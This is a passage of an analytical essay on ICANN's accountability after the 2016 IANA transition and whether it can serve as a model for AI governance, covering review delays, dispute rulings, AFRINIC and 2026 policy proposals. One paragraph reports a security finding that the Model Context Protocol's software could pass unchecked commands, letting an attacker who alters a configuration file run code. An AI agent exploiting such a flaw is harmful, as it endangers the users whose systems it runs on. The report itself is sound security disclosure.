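ICANN has also been slow to carry out the regular reviews that the community insisted on putting in the bylaws. The third review of accountability and transparency finished in May 2020. The next was due to begin by April 2024, but the board postponed it, and ICANN's community turned to redesigning the review system. There were reasonable grounds for the delay, since volunteers were tired and the backlog of earlier recommendations was growing, but it still meant that ICANN could postpone a review of itself.

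### What winning a case achieves

Companies have used the Independent Review Process (IRP) far more than the community has used its powers. Sophia Bekele, the best-known critic of the IRP, argues in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that claimants can win and still get no meaningful remedy. She has a stake in the issue because she founded DotConnectAfrica, which brought the .africa case and lost its fight for the domain. Most of her examples began before the transition. The table separates these older cases from two under the new rules, including .web, which she does not discuss.

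| Dispute | Ruling | Rules | Finding against ICANN | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .africa | July 2015 | Old | The board broke its bylaws in handling DotConnectAfrica's application | ICANN gave the domain to a rival |
| .inc, .llc and .llp | July 2016 | Old | A board committee failed in its duties to Dot Registry, the applicant | Dot Registry recovered fees but did not get the domains |
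| .amazon | July 2017 | Old | The board failed to judge the governments' advice independently | Amazon got the domain |
| .web | May 2021 | New | ICANN failed to decide a complaint about the winning bid | The board rejected the complaint in 2023 |
| .org price limits | December 2022 | New | ICANN broke its transparency rules | The contract stayed as it was |

In 2016, Senator Grassley cited the Dot Registry ruling as his example of "cavalier treatment". According to Bekele, ICANN had to pay $235,000 in fees in that case. Her account of another dispute, over .persiangulf, seems to combine a challenge by the Gulf Cooperation Council with a later claim by a Bahraini company that wanted .gcc.

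The .web case shows how the new process works when a lot of money is involved. In 2016 Nu Dotco won the domain at auction for $135 million, using money from Verisign. The runner-up, Afilias, complained that the secret backing broke the auction rules. The panel agreed that ICANN should have dealt with the complaint, but it declined to award .web to Afilias and sent the question back to the board. Nearly two years later the board sided with Nu Dotco, and Afilias's successor filed another case.

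Bekele's complaint about remedies therefore still applies under the new rules, partly because of how the process is designed. A panel cannot make the board's decisions for it, so a board that must reconsider a decision may lawfully reach the same result. Courts often treat public agencies this way, but ICANN's process is more expensive, with legal fees that Bekele puts at millions of dollars. In the .web case, the process made ICANN answer a question it had avoided for years, although that would be a poor return on the fees for a claimant without Afilias's money.

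### AFRINIC's collapse

A worse failure occurred outside ICANN, at AFRINIC, the Mauritius-based membership body that serves as Africa's regional address registry. AFRINIC tried to take back millions of addresses from one member, Cloud Innovation, which responded with a series of lawsuits. In 2021 a court froze AFRINIC's bank accounts, and in 2022 its board lost the quorum it needed to act. A court-appointed receiver took over in 2023. The receiver annulled a board election in June 2025 after a dispute over proxy votes, and members did not elect a new board until that September.

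AFRINIC kept its registry running through most of this, so anyone watching only its response times would have had little warning that the organisation could no longer govern itself. The other registries and ICANN had no quick way to replace it, so the rescue depended on the courts of Mauritius. AFRINIC was never part of the NTIA contract, so its collapse does not count against PTI. It does show that engineers and network operators can lose control of a self-governing body, and that a national court may be the only authority able to restore it.

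### What Washington kept

The US government gave up its contract with ICANN but kept other sources of influence. ICANN is still a California nonprofit, subject to the state's attorney general and to American courts. In August 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let people with terrorism judgments against Iran seize the country's domain, .ir, because of the harm to everyone else who relied on it. But the court assumed for the sake of argument that a domain could be seized.

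US sanctions also bind ICANN, which may need a Treasury licence to deal with people in some countries. NTIA still has an agreement with Verisign that no longer covers the root zone but limits what Verisign may charge for .com names. The agreement renewed for another six years in November 2024. A president could put pressure on ICANN or Verisign in several ways.

### An easy decade

The system has worked well for ten years. The most alarming predictions, that the root zone would break or that authoritarian governments would take over within a few years, were wrong. The designers deserve credit for the continuity because they chose to keep the same operator, much the same staff and the same task.

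The decade since 2016 is a weak test of the new oversight. NTIA had never refused a change, so its absence gave PTI no reason to perform differently. Suppose, for illustration, that a smooth decade was 95% likely if the new arrangement is sound, and 80% likely if it is fragile but has not been put under much strain. Someone who began 50% confident that it is sound should now be about 54% confident. The years of punctual processing are therefore very little evidence of soundness. The two key replacements and the refusal to disconnect Russia are somewhat stronger evidence, because ICANN could have got them wrong.

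A harder test would be a dispute between the community and a powerful party with a reason to resist. PTI might fail so badly that its customers voted to move the work elsewhere, and ICANN's board might object. Four of the community's five participants might reject a budget that ICANN's management badly wanted. Or the US government might use sanctions to demand that ICANN drop a hostile country's domain. ICANN's policies would require it to refuse, as it refused Ukraine, but it also has to obey US law.

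## Can the transition serve as a model for governing AI?

The transition is a poor model for governing AI in general. ICANN's authority depends on a root zone that everyone on the internet needs, and AI has no equivalent. The transition is a more useful model for one small part of the field, the shared protocols that let AI systems use other software. The main political proposals of late 2026 differ from ICANN's model because they rely on governments to make and enforce the rules.

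### Who makes the comparison

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested ICANN as a model for a global AI body in a Washington Post article that Axios previewed in July 2024. He wanted a US-led coalition to shape the development of AI. He first named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and then ICANN as "another potential model". He described ICANN's origins and purpose but did not explain which of its features an AI body should copy. When he proposed an international forum two years later, he pointed to aviation safety rules, financial standards and the IAEA, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

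In *From Firms to Computation*, Michael Harré of the University of Sydney treats ICANN as a case of polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision-making share authority. He matches it with principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom drew from communities that manage shared resources well. These include clear boundaries, monitoring, a say for the people affected by the rules, and penalties that grow with repeated offences.

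Harré also gives a mathematical model of such penalties. Two players face a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which betraying the other always saves a year in jail. The institution punishes betrayal by adding λk years, where k is the number of times the player has betrayed the other. Once λk exceeds one year, betraying brings more jail time than cooperating. Harré's example of a severe penalty at ICANN is removing directors, but the community has apparently never used that power. He does not estimate how much the threat affects the board, and his account illustrates Ostrom's principles without testing them.

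Judit Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025) draws on ICANN, the IAEA, the World Trade Organisation and the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. Bayer finds that fast, adaptable organisations tend to lack the power to enforce their rules, while those that have it are often politicised and inefficient. She wants the European Union to launch a body in which states, companies, researchers and civil society share power. She borrows ICANN's use of contracts and technical control but does not examine how well either has worked since 2016.

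### One root and many models

In February 2026, Chris McElroy, a search marketing consultant who had sat on internet governance working groups, asked readers a long list of questions in the CircleID article *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. He noted that ICANN manages a root that must be unique, while AI has no root, and asked whether this makes AI harder or easier to govern.

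Mark Datysgeld replied in the comments that the single root had made it possible to capture domain name governance. Rival roots exist, but each computer has to choose one, and a name in a rival root is useless to anyone who has not switched. A company that loses a dispute at ICANN therefore gains little by leaving. But a developer who dislikes a rule about AI can copy a published model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run or retrain it elsewhere. Datysgeld pointed out that existing open models can do many legal and illegal tasks on a consumer graphics card. In his interview with Hendrix, Mueller said that governments may not want the Chinese model DeepSeek, but anybody can copy it.

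AI does have other chokepoints. Datysgeld listed the supply of computing power, the big distribution platforms and the rules companies must follow. He thought governments could use these to decide who operates at scale, probably to the benefit of large companies, but doubted governments could stop people from finding ways around them.

His argument is strongest for models already on hard drives around the world. It is weaker for new frontier models, which take far more computing power to train and are often offered only as an online service. Control over chips or access could at least slow their spread. In June 2026, Anthropic briefly withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a US Commerce Department order restricted foreign access to them, SiliconANGLE reported.

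That example supports the case for governing AI but weakens the comparison with ICANN, because a government gave the order. If computing power and access are the equivalent of the root, the states that control chip exports and license companies already have power over it, and none has offered to give that power up.

Bayer proposes building an artificial bottleneck. Customers reach many powerful models through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests from their software to the AI company's computers. Her proposed organisation would keep a register of APIs for high-risk models and could revoke access for anyone who broke its principles. She also suggests that ICANN create a new top-level domain, .aiapi, for licensed APIs.

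The domain would serve as a label, and Bayer expects much of its effect to come through reputation. An operator that lost its .aiapi name could offer the same model at a .com address. The register would have more force only if companies had to join it, but Bayer presents it as a way to avoid state coercion. She acknowledges that developers could use unregistered or cloned APIs, or keep a model inside a closed system. Someone who downloads a model does not need an outside API.

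### A narrow job with its own income

In her CircleID article, Sophia Bekele, whose company fought ICANN over .africa, compares the organisation to the keeper of an address book. ICANN does not tell people what they can say online. This limit makes agreement easier, because governments that disagree about censorship can still agree that .fr should point to the right servers.

Bayer wants to keep her organisation's mandate narrow for the same reason, limiting it to catastrophic risks and leaving privacy, bias and market regulation to others. But a narrow mandate can still require difficult judgments. PTI's staff can check whether a request came from the right contact and whether a server responds. A body that polices catastrophic risk would have to predict what a new model could do and decide how much danger is acceptable.

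In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) doubts that AI governance can be narrow in scope. He argues that "AI" is a loose name for many uses of computing, and that governing it would mean controlling data, chips, cloud services, networks and software, over which no state has supreme authority. If he is right, the comparison is between managing one small file, the DNS root zone, and governing most of the digital economy. Legislators could avoid some of this difficulty by regulating only the few companies that train the most powerful models, but that would leave many of AI's everyday harms to other laws.

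Funding is another difference between ICANN and a body governing AI. Charles Mok, a Stanford research scholar and longtime ICANN participant, explains in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that ICANN has a regular income because every domain name must be unique, so companies can charge for each one. ICANN uses some of this money to help people take part in its work. An AI body could charge for licences, but companies would have little reason to pay unless they needed one to do business. Without that requirement, the body would have to depend on funding from governments or the companies it was meant to oversee.

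### Nobody in NTIA's position

Mok also thinks ICANN's founders were lucky that the US government, which held the authority, wanted to hand it over. Many people shared the goal of "one world, one Internet", but he asks whether any sane person wants "one world, one AI". Most countries regard a fragmented internet as a loss, but they see having their own AI as a way to protect their independence, languages and cultures.

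No government holds a contract over AI like the one NTIA held over the IANA functions, so none can offer the trade that produced ICANN's reforms, in which ICANN accepted more accountability in return for independence. AI companies already make most of their own decisions, so an offer of independence would give them little reason to accept new checks. A government would have to threaten them with restrictions instead, which would require it to stay involved.

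Mok is even more pessimistic about the conditions AI governance would start from. He argues that American AI policy serves large companies, that China's government has captured its large companies, and that neither arrangement leaves room for civil society.

### Mistakes that are harder to undo

Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN director, has more hope for multistakeholder governance of AI. In an April 2026 statement to a UN consultation, reproduced in his CircleID article *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*, he argued that companies, engineers, civil society and governments should all help govern AI. But he said AI carries greater risks than the internet and can act with much more autonomy, as when a weapon identifies a person and decides to kill.

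Kleinwächter, who supports the multistakeholder model, concluded that AI needs binding rules far more than the internet did. He wrote that engineers could run the internet from day to day without high risks, "as ICANN has demonstrated since the 2016 IANA transition". Root zone errors can do serious damage, but operators can correct a bad entry, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them.

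Outsiders can also check ICANN's work more easily than that of AI companies. Anyone can download the root zone file and see whether a domain has disappeared. SiliconANGLE notes that companies train frontier models inside data centres with little outside visibility, so it is hard to verify that they are following agreed rules. An AI body would need inspectors with a right to enter those data centres, which ICANN's community has never needed to monitor the root zone.

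Mueller, who took part in the transition and still defends it, also concedes that the multistakeholder model has a limit. He is much more suspicious of regulation than Kleinwächter and doubted that states could govern AI, but he told Hendrix that purely multistakeholder institutions did not seem able to impose "hard forms of regulation" either. He did not know what the answer was.

### The argument between Mok and Bekele

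Bekele thought Mok was recommending ICANN as a template and attacked him for it, citing ICANN's arbitration record. In her view, an AI institution should be able to examine misconduct beyond the boardroom and should give developing countries a share in writing the rules.

Mok replied in March 2026 that Bekele had misread him and that ICANN "cannot be a model for AI governance". Bekele then quoted a passage calling ICANN a "potential model", which she said Mok had written on LinkedIn in July 2024. The passage comes from Altman's Washington Post article. Mok may only have shared it, so it is poor evidence that he changed his mind.

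Mok and Bekele both reject ICANN as a template, so they agree more than their exchange suggests. Mok values it because civil society had a place there from the beginning, which he says is not true of AI governance. Bekele replies that a place means little if the organisation can ignore the people who hold it. ICANN's record partly supports both views, because it has been much better at letting people take part than at giving them a remedy.

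### Shared protocols for AI agents

The comparison works better for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software such as email or databases. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to these tools. OpenAI and Google have since backed it, and it supports more than 170,000 tools. As with an internet standard, each new user makes it more valuable to the others, so it becomes harder to leave.

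In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) compared the governance of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with that of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the engineers' body that writes most internet standards. They asked whether the people who depend on shared infrastructure can remove those who run it, a question familiar from the IANA transition, though they did not use ICANN as their model. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation.

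| | IETF | MCP and its foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing leaders | Ten randomly selected contributors fill many of the senior posts | MCP's leaders join by invitation; eight companies each appoint a member of the foundation's board |
| Length of service | Mostly two-year terms | MCP's two lead maintainers serve for life |
| Removing leaders | Twenty eligible participants can trigger a recall committee, which can remove a leader by a three-quarters vote | The community has no way to remove them |

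The foundation's charter allows no more than eight companies in the top tier of membership. The next tier shares one seat on the board, and lower tiers have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block can each veto changes to the charter. Only MCP's two lead maintainers can propose changes to the protocol's own governance.

Anthropic's donation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) superficially resembles a small IANA transition, because a single owner handed shared infrastructure to a nonprofit. But NTIA made stronger accountability a condition of giving up its role, while Anthropic's donation left MCP's lead maintainers in charge. MCP had no equivalent of the names community that could delay the donation until it gained a way to remove those maintainers.

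A dispute from April 2026 shows why this could matter. The security firm OX Security reported that MCP's official software could pass commands to a computer's operating system without checking them, so an attacker who altered a configuration file might be able to run malicious code. Anthropic replied that the software was designed for trusted configurations and that application developers were responsible for safeguards. One proposed fix would have broken many existing connections until their developers updated them. Anthropic may have been right about the engineering, but users who disagreed could not replace the people who made the decision.

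Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that anyone has abused this power, and they admit that concentrated control might help MCP's leaders fix security problems quickly. Unhappy users could copy MCP and start a rival, but its large corporate following would make this difficult. The IETF is also less equal in practice than under its rules. Companies pay employees to take part, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards from 2010 to 2019.

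The lesson is useful but limited, because the governance of the Model Context Protocol affects how AI agents connect to tools but gives nobody the power to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

### The politics of 2026

The US government has shown no wish to repeat its role in the transition. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Earlier that month, according to Kleinwächter's CircleID article, the United States had voted against the UN resolution that appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI. Kratsios objected to bureaucracy and centralised control, so a looser, distributed system would arguably escape his criticism. But he did not invite anyone to design one, as NTIA had done for IANA in 2014.

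The White House turned to the companies instead. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary agreement. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was also considering making the commitments binding.

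Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like that of employees;
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement;
- measures to control the pace of frontier development.

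Amodei still believes that companies can raise one another's standards by example, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But he now wants a law that applies to its competitors too. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that law's terms, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals met a "chilly reception" outside the company. His earlier plan also called for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a modest exception to Mueller's view that rival states cannot govern technology together.

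On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an urgent agreement between nations that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. Experts and companies would have roles in such an agreement, but Burnham said AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments".

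Amodei and Burnham would both keep governments involved, whereas the transition left them out by ending NTIA's role. Their plans are closer to ordinary regulation, with outside experts supplying knowledge that officials lack. Others can also speak in many forums. The first round of online consultations for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew 368 requests for speaking time, and China has proposed a separate cooperation organisation in Shanghai. However, these forums do not make decisions that companies would have to obey.

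Burnham hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The United States and China are both members, so a compact backed by the whole group would need the support of the US government, which rejected global AI governance in New Delhi.
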